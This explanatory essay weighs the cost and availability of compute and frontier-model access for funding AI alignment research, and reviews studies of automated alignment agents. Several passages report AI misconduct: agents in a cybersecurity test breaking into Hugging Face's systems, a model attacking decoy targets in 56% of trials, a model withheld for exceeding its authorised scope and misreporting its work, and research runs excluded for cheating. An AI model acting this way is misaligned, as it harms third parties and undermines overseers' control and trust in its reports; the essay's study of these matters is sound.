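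The winter's price rise, from $1.70 to $2.35 per GPU-hour, reduces what a donor can buy with $10 million from 5.9 million GPU-hours to 4.3 million. If a new model does twice as much work per GPU-hour, however, the donor gets 45% more work for the same money. The price of the work the old model did in one GPU-hour falls 31%, from $1.70 to half of $2.35, or about $1.18.

The donor breaks even if a model increases the research work done per GPU-hour by 38%. A smaller improvement leaves the donor worse off, even if the same model has transformed someone else's business.

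Two studies suggest that improvements have usually been much bigger than this, at least on tests. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measured how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score fell. The price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 a year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were also the most recent, so they might not last.

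In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated a smaller figure, with the price of a given level of performance falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. They measured the cost of running the whole test, which is closer to what a donor cares about than the price per token, because a model with cheap tokens may use many of them to reach an answer.

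They also tried to isolate the part due to better algorithms by looking at open-weight models, where companies' profit margins matter less, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This left a factor of about 3 a year. That number is more useful for a world with fast AI progress and a chip shortage, because hardware might stop getting cheaper and competition might weaken.

If rents kept rising as fast as they did between October 2025 and March 2026, they would a little more than double in a year. If algorithms still became three times as efficient over that year, the price of a fixed capability would fall by about a quarter, which is slower than its recent decline. Rents would have to triple every year to cancel the efficiency gain.

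A donor may not want a fixed capability, however. Last year's best model is cheap for everybody, so researchers may already have used it for whatever it does well. If the unsolved problems need this year's best model, the donor has to pay this year's price. Waiting for the price to drop is also a poor option when there is a deadline. If the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, waiting six months makes the same capability only about two or three times cheaper, and when progress is fast, six months could be a large part of the time left.

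### What a completed task costs

A donor who funds research ultimately wants usable results, and what those cost depends on how often the AI system succeeds:

cost per completed task = (cost of tokens per attempt + cost of checking per attempt) / success rate

If the success rate is 20%, the donor pays for five attempts on average for each success. A stronger model may use more tokens per attempt because it thinks for longer, runs more experiments or works with several copies of itself, but it may also need fewer attempts.

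These invented numbers show how the answer can go either way.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 2 million | 10 million |
| Price per million tokens | $5 | $10 |
| Success rate | 20% | 60% |
| Cost per completed task, if checking is free | $50 | $167 |
| Cost per completed task, if a person spends $200 checking each attempt | $1,050 | $500 |

If a computer can check the results for free, a completed task costs more than three times as much with the newer model, so a sensible donor would keep using the older one. If a person has to check every attempt, the newer model cuts the cost of a completed task by more than half, to $500. Even if its tokens were free, that cost would only fall to $333.

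So people who complain that AI is getting more expensive and people who say its price is collapsing can both be right about their own tasks. The Indian startups' rising bills don't show whether each task is getting more expensive, because the startups may be completing more tasks as well as using more tokens for each one. SemiAnalysis reports that it used billions of tokens in one week, at an average of around $5 per million, and judged that the time saved was worth far more. But it used them for work such as charts, data collection and financial models, where its staff could presumably tell quickly whether the output was good.

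Fast progress can also let donors buy work that AI labour couldn't do before at any price. When a new model succeeds one time in ten at a task where earlier models always failed, that task becomes possible to buy, though still expensive. This may be the biggest gain that fast progress offers a donor, and averages over existing tests miss it entirely. The cost of tokens doesn't show whether AI systems have reached that point for alignment research.

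### When money can't buy the chips

In early 2026, a donor willing to pay the market price couldn't reliably get chips, although everything so far assumes they could. On-demand H100s had sold out by February. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for 64 older Nvidia chips, a small order by industry standards, half of them had nothing available. Buyers had already reserved all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

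Some customers could still get chips by paying very high prices. They were competing to pay $14 an hour for each of Amazon's spare B200s, and at that price $10 million buys about 710,000 GPU-hours. Others got chips by accepting a longer contract, paying more upfront or starting on a date that suited the seller. Some of the biggest neoclouds stopped renting out single servers.

Charities are at a disadvantage in this kind of queue. A research group might want a few dozen chips for three weeks before a deadline and none for the next two months. A cloud company that can lease its whole building to an AI company for five years has little reason to serve such a customer.

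AI companies contribute to the shortage by holding on to chips. They dominate contracts of four to five years, which often cover clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts (a 50-megawatt cluster holds about 24,000 Nvidia GB300 chips). In early 2026 they were also renting chips on shorter terms and renewing their leases on old H100s, so those chips did not come back onto the market.

Fast progress could make this much worse. An AI company with spare chips can sell tokens to customers or use the chips for its own research. If its models become good enough to speed up AI research, an hour of chip time may be worth more to the company for research than any customer would pay. The company could then raise token prices until most customers leave, keep prices the same but limit how much each customer can use, or stop selling its best model.

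There are reasons to doubt the extreme version of this prediction. AI companies need revenue to pay for their chips, and a company that stopped serving its customers would lose them to a competitor. Still, during an intelligence explosion, a company might value next year's model more than this year's revenue, particularly if its investors agreed.

Rationing would matter more to a donor than a high price. Suppose a donor has $10 million, compute rents for $2.35 per GPU-hour, and nobody will supply more than a million GPU-hours. The donor can spend only $2.35 million on compute, and the other $7.65 million has to go to something else. An extra dollar buys no compute, even though it would buy about 25 minutes of GPU time at the published price. During a shortage, a price index can therefore make money look much more useful than it is.

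### Fixing a price early

A donor who expects a shortage could try to buy compute before it happens, most obviously through a long rental contract. In October 2025, $10 million would have leased about 670 H100s for a year at $1.70 an hour each, but by March 2026 it would have leased only about 490. Mint reported that growing companies were signing three-year contracts and even buying chips to protect themselves.

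A contract has the big advantage of supplying actual chips, but the donor has to pay for every hour, including those when no researcher has anything to run. A contract at $1.70 an hour is cheaper than paying $2.35 an hour as needed only if researchers use the chips at least 72% of the time. The donor might sublet idle chips, as some tenants were doing in early 2026, but an alignment charity's staff probably don't want to run a small cloud business.

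The donor also has to choose the chip years before knowing what future models will need. And a contract secures AI labour only from open-weight models, since it doesn't affect the token prices that companies charge for closed ones. If the best open-weight model turns out to be too weak for the research, the donor will have the right to a lot of cheap chip time but no suitable model to run.

The other way to fix a price is with a future, a contract whose value depends on a price at a later date. In May 2026, CME Group (2026), the largest operator of derivatives exchanges, announced that it would launch futures on GPU rents. According to *The new currency for the AI economy*, each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, and buyers can choose any month up to three years ahead. Separate contracts track Silicon Data's indexes for the H100 and the B200.

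Suppose a research group plans to rent 1,000 H100s for one month next year. It buys 1,000 futures contracts at $2.77 per GPU-hour. If the rent rises to $4, the chips cost $2.92 million, but the futures pay the group about $898,000. If the rent falls to $1.70, the chips cost $1.24 million, but the group loses about $781,000 on the futures. Either way, it spends about $2.02 million, which is what the chips would have cost at $2.77.

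These contracts settle in cash, so the exchange doesn't supply chips. In a shortage like that of early 2026, the group could make a good profit on its futures and still be unable to find 1,000 H100s. The contracts protect against high prices but not against rationing, which may be the bigger danger when AI progress is fast.

Compute derivatives might also fail to match what the group rents. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* gives the example of a company that rents H200s in one region and has to hedge with an index of H100s or B200s from elsewhere. The founder of a rival marketplace told Axios that compute "fails every measure of being a commodity", though his own product depends on that claim being true.

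Another difficulty is that GPU-hours can't be stored. If gold for delivery next year is too expensive compared with gold today, traders can buy some now, store it and sell it later, which pushes the two prices back together. They can't do this with compute, because an unused GPU-hour is lost. A working paper described in the same article concludes that the price of a compute future reflects the rents traders expect, plus a premium for risk. So, as with AI stocks, the hedge helps only with price changes that traders didn't expect.

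Even so, compute futures might suit a mission hedger better than AI stocks do. They pay out when chips become expensive, which is close to what the donor is worried about. They also require only a deposit, so the donor could keep most of their money in a diversified portfolio. But chip rents fell for more than two years while AI was improving quickly, so a donor who held such a hedge throughout might have lost money on it despite the fast progress.

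Few donors could have bought a compute derivative at the end of 2026. In August, a second announcement from CME Group (2026) set October 5 as the launch date for its contracts, subject to review by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Ten days later, the CFTC asked the public for comments on compute derivatives. Sidley's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) lists opaque pricing and market concentration among the regulator's concerns. Private deals set most rental prices for compute, and a large cloud or AI company might be able to move an index it was also betting on.

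The launch date passed without approval. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) that the CFTC had extended its review to November 9. The Financial Times then reported a delay of at least 60 days, which would make early 2027 the earliest possible start, according to a summary in 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had already complained about the long review, according to Bautzer's *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (2026).

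Compute futures launched in Europe first. On December 3, 2026, Compute Desk (2026) announced that futures based on its rental indexes for four Nvidia chips were available on an exchange regulated in Cyprus. These also settle in cash, and only professional traders admitted as members of the exchange can buy them. A charity would need to qualify as a member or find one willing to take the other side of a private deal. It would also need to find enough sellers at a reasonable price, which is seldom easy in a new market.

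## Will AI companies sell safety researchers the access they need?

A donor with plenty of chips still needs a good model to run on them. The companies with the strongest models don't let customers run their own copies, but they sell access to most of these models to anyone who can pay. Whether that access is enough depends on the research and on whether the companies keep selling it as their models become more powerful.

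### What different research needs

Ordinary paid access to a model is enough for much alignment research and for most tests of everyday behaviour. A team can use the model to write code, run experiments and read papers without telling the company what the work is for.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. Experiments that plant a hidden bad behaviour in a model depend on it. Researchers need either the model's parameters or a company willing to do the training for them.

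Other experiments need a model that won't refuse. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a monitoring system would catch an AI agent that sabotages its employer's code. The test needs a model that will attempt the sabotage, but companies train their models to refuse such requests. Even if the model complies, a separate filter may block the output, or the company may suspend the researcher's account.

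Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the activity inside its network, so an API that returns only text is of little use to them.

Some researchers also want access to models that a company hasn't released. They may want to find problems before release, or to use AI labour as good as what the company's own staff have. The second reason matters more for a donor who plans to buy research in bulk, because a company that uses a much better model in-house will probably get the easy results first.

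### What is on sale

The price of ordinary access looks good for the donor, at least at OpenAI. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model in November 2026. That is 20% less than its predecessor cost. The model is also the first OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for self-improvement, which the company says means it speeds up AI research about as much as giving every researcher a very capable assistant engineer.

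The companies' programmes for safety researchers mostly offer small discounts on this same product. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes grants of up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year on any public model. Applicants must belong to a research organisation or a nonprofit that does research. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and takes another four to six weeks to issue the credits, so somebody who just misses a review can wait more than four months.

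Risky-Bench estimates that testing one agent takes 100 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, that would cost $2,800, so a $1,000 grant would pay for about a third of the test.

Both companies have made bigger offers to scientists in general. Anthropic's AI for Science scheme gave up to $20,000 in credits, according to the University of British Columbia's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). In July 2026, OpenAI promised 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free use of its frontier models (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, 2026). That offer is limited to selected academic institutions, so it could help an alignment group at a university but perhaps not an independent charity.

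The other kinds of access are much harder to buy. Anthropic refers researchers who want to do fine-tuning to a preview on Amazon's cloud, but the announcement it links to is from July 2024 and is about Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that was far from the frontier by 2026. Anthropic encourages people who study jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) to apply to a bug bounty programme, which pays for the flaws they find. OpenAI also holds safety researchers to its ordinary usage policy, and suggests that anyone suspended by mistake should appeal.

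OpenAI has gone further for cybersecurity. A blog summary by ice-ice-bear (2026) describes three versions of GPT-5.5 available in May 2026. Most customers got the standard safeguards, people who had proved they did defensive security work got fewer refusals, and a small group authorised to test systems by attacking them got the most permissive version. A company could do the same for alignment researchers if it were willing to vet them. But the permissive versions can fall behind the public ones. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, Infobae reported that verified defenders still had to use earlier models, and OpenAI gave no date for upgrading them.

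### Safeguards that get in the way

A more awkward problem for a donor who wants long automated research projects is that safeguards on the newest models may interrupt the work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a monitor that checks GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, and warned that it may wrongly stop work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, including long-running agent tasks. Somebody using ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, may be able to review the action and continue, but if the agent is running through the API, the task stops.

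Automated alignment researchers run for a long time, usually through an API, and often study subjects such as deception and sabotage. OpenAI gave no rate for these false alarms, but if there were one per 100 hours of harmless work, about a fifth of 24-hour runs would stop early. A team can limit the damage by saving progress and restarting, but then somebody has to watch the agents, which removes part of their advantage over human labour.

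Safeguards can also prevent outsiders from checking a company's claims. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI then built a test with decoy targets to see if a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead. In the versions that imitated the original cybersecurity test, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its normal safeguards, tried to reach the decoys 56% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

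Repeating that experiment would be a sensible use of a safety grant. But an ordinary customer gets the model and its safeguards together, so they couldn't tell whether a good result came from a well-behaved model or from a filter that stopped a badly behaved one.

### Why companies sell, and why they hold back

The obvious reason for AI companies to sell access is revenue. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic was days from listing its shares and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Neither would gain much by turning paying customers away. If a company sells to everyone, safety researchers can also buy access even when the company dislikes their work.

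Companies have a reputational reason to help researchers in particular. Independent researchers can find faults that staff missed, and their praise is more convincing than a company's own. Infobae pointed out that OpenAI chose and published all the performance figures in the GPT-6.2 announcement, with no independent measurements. But outsiders may find something embarrassing, so this reason is weaker for a company that expects bad news.

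A company might not sell researchers access because it wants the chips for its own research, worries that criminals will misuse the model, does not want to supply a rival, or has to obey a government that forbids the sale. Events in 2026 give some evidence of how much each reason matters.

Security concerns have mostly led companies to restrict particular abilities, and to withhold whole models for shorter periods. In April 2026 Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected organisations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) said this model and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen in its testing. By mid-June Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards on cybersecurity work, while it kept a related model, Mythos 5, under tighter control.

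OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. A limited set of organisations got it on September 3, and paying ChatGPT users and API developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. A delay of days hardly matters to researchers who want a model that can code and run experiments, and even two months is tolerable unless progress is very fast. But researchers who study dangerous abilities may find that the public version lacks the abilities they want to study.

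Government pressure was more abrupt. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own non-American staff (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the dispute concerned a possible way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, an issue Anthropic considered narrow.

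The department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Researchers could still use older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, but nearly three weeks is a long interruption for a study that compares current models. A longer order might have hurt some researchers more than others. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans might have kept the model while alignment researchers in London lost it.

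In September, OpenAI briefly stopped training its most capable systems. According to Bloomberg, it resumed only shortly before it released GPT-6.2 in November, after cutting off the models' internet access. In late September it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment problems. The model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Outside researchers would probably have learned more from GPT-6.1 than from a better-behaved model, but they couldn't buy access to it. They had to wait nearly two months for GPT-6.2, in which OpenAI had presumably fixed some of the most interesting faults.

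A donor should want OpenAI to hold back unsafe models, but a company that withholds a model from the public also shuts out safety researchers who might help with the problem, unless it makes an exception for them.

Such exceptions may become more common. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. These evaluators could see models and safeguards that customers can't buy access to. But the pledges are about checking the companies' work, so they wouldn't necessarily let a donor run thousands of research agents on an unreleased model.

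The company did not give a chip shortage as its reason in any of these cases. That is mildly reassuring, although a company that wanted to keep its best model to itself might well prefer to cite safety. These cases are also weak evidence about what would happen in an intelligence explosion, when keeping a model in-house could be worth far more than it was in 2026.

### Would an early contract hold?

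A donor who expects companies to stop selling access could try to sign a contract while they still want customers. The best recent evidence on how this might go comes from Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose between several companies' models. SpaceX, which also owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, bought Cursor in August 2026.

On August 28, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end Cursor's contract. OpenAI said its experience with Elon Musk's other companies meant it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time after a change of ownership in which to cancel. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided, proposed a cutoff of November 12, and said it wouldn't supply future models in the meantime.

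So the contract protected Cursor for 76 days, and only for models it already had. If the length of task that frontier models can do doubles every four months, then by the cutoff date a customer with only August's models could do tasks only about two-thirds as long as a customer with the newest models could.

IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interpreted the withdrawal as using model access against a competitor, since OpenAI sells Codex to the same programmers. It also noted that programmers could keep using OpenAI's models inside Cursor if they bought access directly from OpenAI. An alignment group that gets model access through another company should therefore have its own account with the developer where possible.

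OpenAI then reversed its decision, extending Cursor's access on November 12 and announcing a new agreement on December 2, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Under the agreement, Cursor, by then called Grok Build, would get the GPT-6 family, including Astra, with stronger protections on how customers use the models and their output.

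Neither company gave the financial terms or a full explanation. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from the news site TechCrunch. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before listing its shares, and SpaceX may have hoped to sell OpenAI data-centre capacity, as it already does to Anthropic for a reported $1.25 billion a month. If those guesses are even partly right, Cursor kept its access because it had something OpenAI wanted, and few charities have that kind of leverage.

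A safety funder could ask for better terms than Cursor had. The contract might guarantee a certain number of tokens per month from the best model the company sells to anyone, require a long notice period, and bar the company from cancelling without a serious breach. Such a contract would be worth having if the company kept selling to businesses but wanted to drop small or troublesome customers. If the company stopped selling its best model altogether, though, the contract would only guarantee access to an older one.

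The donor could try to have the contract cover models that only the company's staff use. The company would almost certainly insist on exceptions for security and for the law, and after the events of 2026 it's easy to imagine it using both. A contract with Anthropic could hardly have kept Fable 5 running in June. If the company broke the agreement, a court might award the donor money, perhaps years later, but the donor still couldn't do the research. A compute future that settles in cash has the same weakness.

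A public promise of compute is weaker still. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on Superalignment, its name for the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the work over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips.

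OpenAI also promised less than it seemed to. The pledge was for 20% of the compute it had in 2023, and the company was growing quickly. If its compute had tripled every year, that amount would have been about 2% of the total two years later. OpenAI didn't say how fast the team would get its share, so for most of the four years nobody could easily prove that the company was behind. An enforceable agreement would have to specify quantities and dates, and name somebody outside the company who could complain.

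An early contract seems to protect fairly well against small disruptions but poorly against the one that matters most. A donor might do better to spread the work across several companies. In June 2026, an alignment group whose software could switch from Fable 5 to a GPT model would have lost a few days at most.

### Open-weight models as the fallback

If every company restricted its best models, researchers could still rent chips and run an open-weight model. Open-weight models are already the main option for fine-tuning, interpretability and work that models tend to refuse. How much the restrictions would matter to a donor depends on how much worse the AI labour would be than that of the restricted models.

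Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, up from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025. Its researchers measured the lag using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better.

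The "not significantly better" standard is generous to open-weight models. The researchers repeatedly resampled the test scores to estimate the index's uncertainty, and they counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open-weight models in the data, scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

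To see what this means for AI labour, suppose the length of task that the best models can do, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles at a steady rate. If open-weight models follow the same path some months later, the tasks they can do are shorter by a factor of

2^(−lag / doubling time)

The table shows the longest task the fallback can handle, as a share of the longest task the best closed model can handle. If the fallback is four months behind and task length doubles every four months, that share is half.

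| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| 6 months | 55% | 35% | 13% |
| 8 months | 45% | 25% | 6% |

The fallback therefore gets relatively worse as progress speeds up, unless the lag shrinks as well. This weakens the donor's argument, because they hoped to buy the most AI labour when progress is fast.

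Results on private tests are a reason to take the eight-month row seriously. Epoch AI warned that open-weight models tend to do worse on these tests, whose questions developers can't practise on. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared private and public tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also said the larger figure may be too high, because people who test open-weight models on private questions often rent them from third parties, some of which may run them badly.

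Estimates of how far open-weight models lag the frontier in particular subjects mostly fall between four and eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for understanding how to assemble IKEA furniture. AISI estimated four to seven months for cybersecurity in July, down from a range of six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. None of these results tests alignment research, but they suggest that the lag is months, not years.

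All of these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders could test. If companies keep their best models to themselves, the gap between a donor's AI labour and a company's will be larger than any of these figures, and outsiders may be unable to measure it.

A model that handles tasks half as long can still do a lot of useful work, because people can often break a project into smaller pieces. Suppose a project would take a skilled person 40 hours, and a closed model succeeds half the time on eight-hour pieces while an open-weight model succeeds half the time on four-hour pieces. If a person spends $200 checking each attempt, as in the earlier example, checking costs about $2,000 with the closed model and $4,000 with the open one. If the open model could only handle two-hour pieces, checking would cost about $8,000, which is expensive but not hopeless. Open-weight models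 are also much cheaper to run, which makes up some of the difference. This approach doesn't work for research that nobody knows how to break up.

There is also evidence that the best open-weight models are good enough for real work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM 5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on unpatched versions, for about $1,000 per attack. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

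Some people who want to automate alignment research outside the AI companies think better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) could make up for having an older model. They suggest building it now, so that each new model can start work immediately. This seems like a good use of money whether or not companies restrict access, since the same software can usually run a closed model too. But AI companies can also build good scaffolding, and they have better models and more engineers.

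The fallback depends on developers continuing to publish strong open-weight models. Most of the leading ones in Epoch AI's data come from Chinese companies, which could start charging for their best work or face new rules from their own government or others. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk did not yet seem to cover open-weight models. Cheap attacks on Firefox may lead the White House to include them.

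Open-weight developers may also find it harder to keep up if companies stop selling access to closed models. Some of them probably distil closed models, which means training their own models on the closed models' output. They can't do this with a model that only another company's staff can use.

Nobody can take back a model that researchers have already downloaded, which AISI considers a serious risk when the model has dangerous abilities. For a donor, this guarantees a minimum level of AI labour that neither a company nor a government can easily remove. That minimum rises only if developers keep publishing better models. If they stopped today, and closed models kept doubling the length of the tasks they can handle every four months, then in a year the best open-weight model would handle tasks about one-sixteenth as long as the best closed model could.

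## How much alignment research can AI systems do, and at what cost?

By mid-2026, AI agents could outscore experienced researchers on some alignment problems whose answers a computer could grade. They did much worse at turning an open question into a publishable paper. A donor estimating q, the research output from one unit of compute, therefore has to decide which kind of research to buy.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

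People may one day have to train AI systems that are better than they are at the task, and some of their corrections will be wrong. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, using two AI models. A weak model labels the training examples and makes many mistakes. The researchers then look for a way to train a stronger model on those labels so that it outperforms the weak one.

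They measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model gets if it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 65% has a PGR of 0.25, and one that gets 79% has a PGR of 0.95.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on this problem. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student model had 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to pick which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

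As the human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in tokens and compute.

Each agent could train models in its own workspace and read the other agents' findings and code. It sent its student's predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data, and this made a big difference. Without assigned starting points, agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plainer account of the same study. Agents also did worse when made to follow a fixed series of steps. With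 more freedom, they ran tests that took little compute before committing to a full training run.

Most of the winning ideas were simple. One method, with a PGR of 0.68, first trained the student on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them with smaller adjustments. The authors called a few other ideas alien but could still follow how those ideas worked.

The figure of 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit unlimited predictions and keep whatever happened to do well on that test. Testing the methods on other tasks is a fairer check. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 when the models judged solutions to maths problems and 0.47 when they judged computer code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code.

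Anthropic also acknowledged that it had picked a problem unusually well suited to automation. Few alignment problems have a single number that measures progress toward a solution.

### Ten failures, about 150 attempts each

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried to train known faults out of existing models, which is closer to everyday safety work. They chose ten faults, including deception, power seeking, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, they selected three to five existing public benchmarks and checked samples by hand.

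For each fault, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results, and another AI model would check that the code obeyed the rules and matched the paper. The method was then used to train an open-weight model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. The rules barred agents from training the model on their own answers or on those of any stronger model, so the gains had to come from the method.

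A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 57%. A method that brings no improvement on one benchmark scores zero overall, whatever its other results, so it is hard to win by doing very well on one easy test.

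The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten faults, the top method also scored higher than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly held up in tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model writes conversations to draw out bad behaviour and another judges the replies.

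The winning method for deception is an example of what the agents produced. The model gave correct answers to certain factual questions when asked plainly, but false ones when a user put pressure on it. The agent trained it to give the same answer in both cases. It also added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, which were meant to teach the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything a user said.

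Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%, for cheating. None of the methods they reported came from those runs.

A more serious worry is that the repairs may have damaged the models in other ways. The researchers rejected any method that clearly made a model worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions, but their tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them.

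The results also depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When a team of agents had only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), their best method closed 71% of the gap on it, but only 2% and −12% on two other prompt injection benchmarks. Agents can improve a score at low cost, but somebody has to make sure that the improvement is worth paying for.

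### Were the human comparisons fair?

In both studies, people and agents had different tasks. In the April study, the two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, compared with the agents' 800.

The August study had a better sample of people but put them at a greater disadvantage. It collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test it and use the results to improve it. For all seven faults that people worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

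The agents had around 150 scored attempts at each fault, and the best of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. If 150 methods were all equally good and noise typically moved each score by 3 points, the top-scoring method would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues raised this problem and did not treat their result as a direct comparison. They thought the result supported a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

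The agents' lead over human researchers is less impressive than the most quotable figures suggest. In Anthropic's summary, agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and humans closed 20%, but the 85% is an average over the winners of several automated searches, while the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. The same summary puts the agents' best method 20% ahead of the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed around 60–70% of the gap. The researcher who wrote it had one try and came up with the same central idea as the agent.

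The agents did no better in 30 searches that each began from one researcher's proposal than in 30 where they chose their own direction. This doesn't mean they could have managed without human research, because all of them read the literature first, and on sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on one published approach.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found in October that people still played a pivotal role in directing research agents, particularly in coming up with ideas. This seems to conflict with the August study, but both results could easily be right, because the October task was to create benchmarks, while in the August study people had chosen the benchmarks before the agents started.

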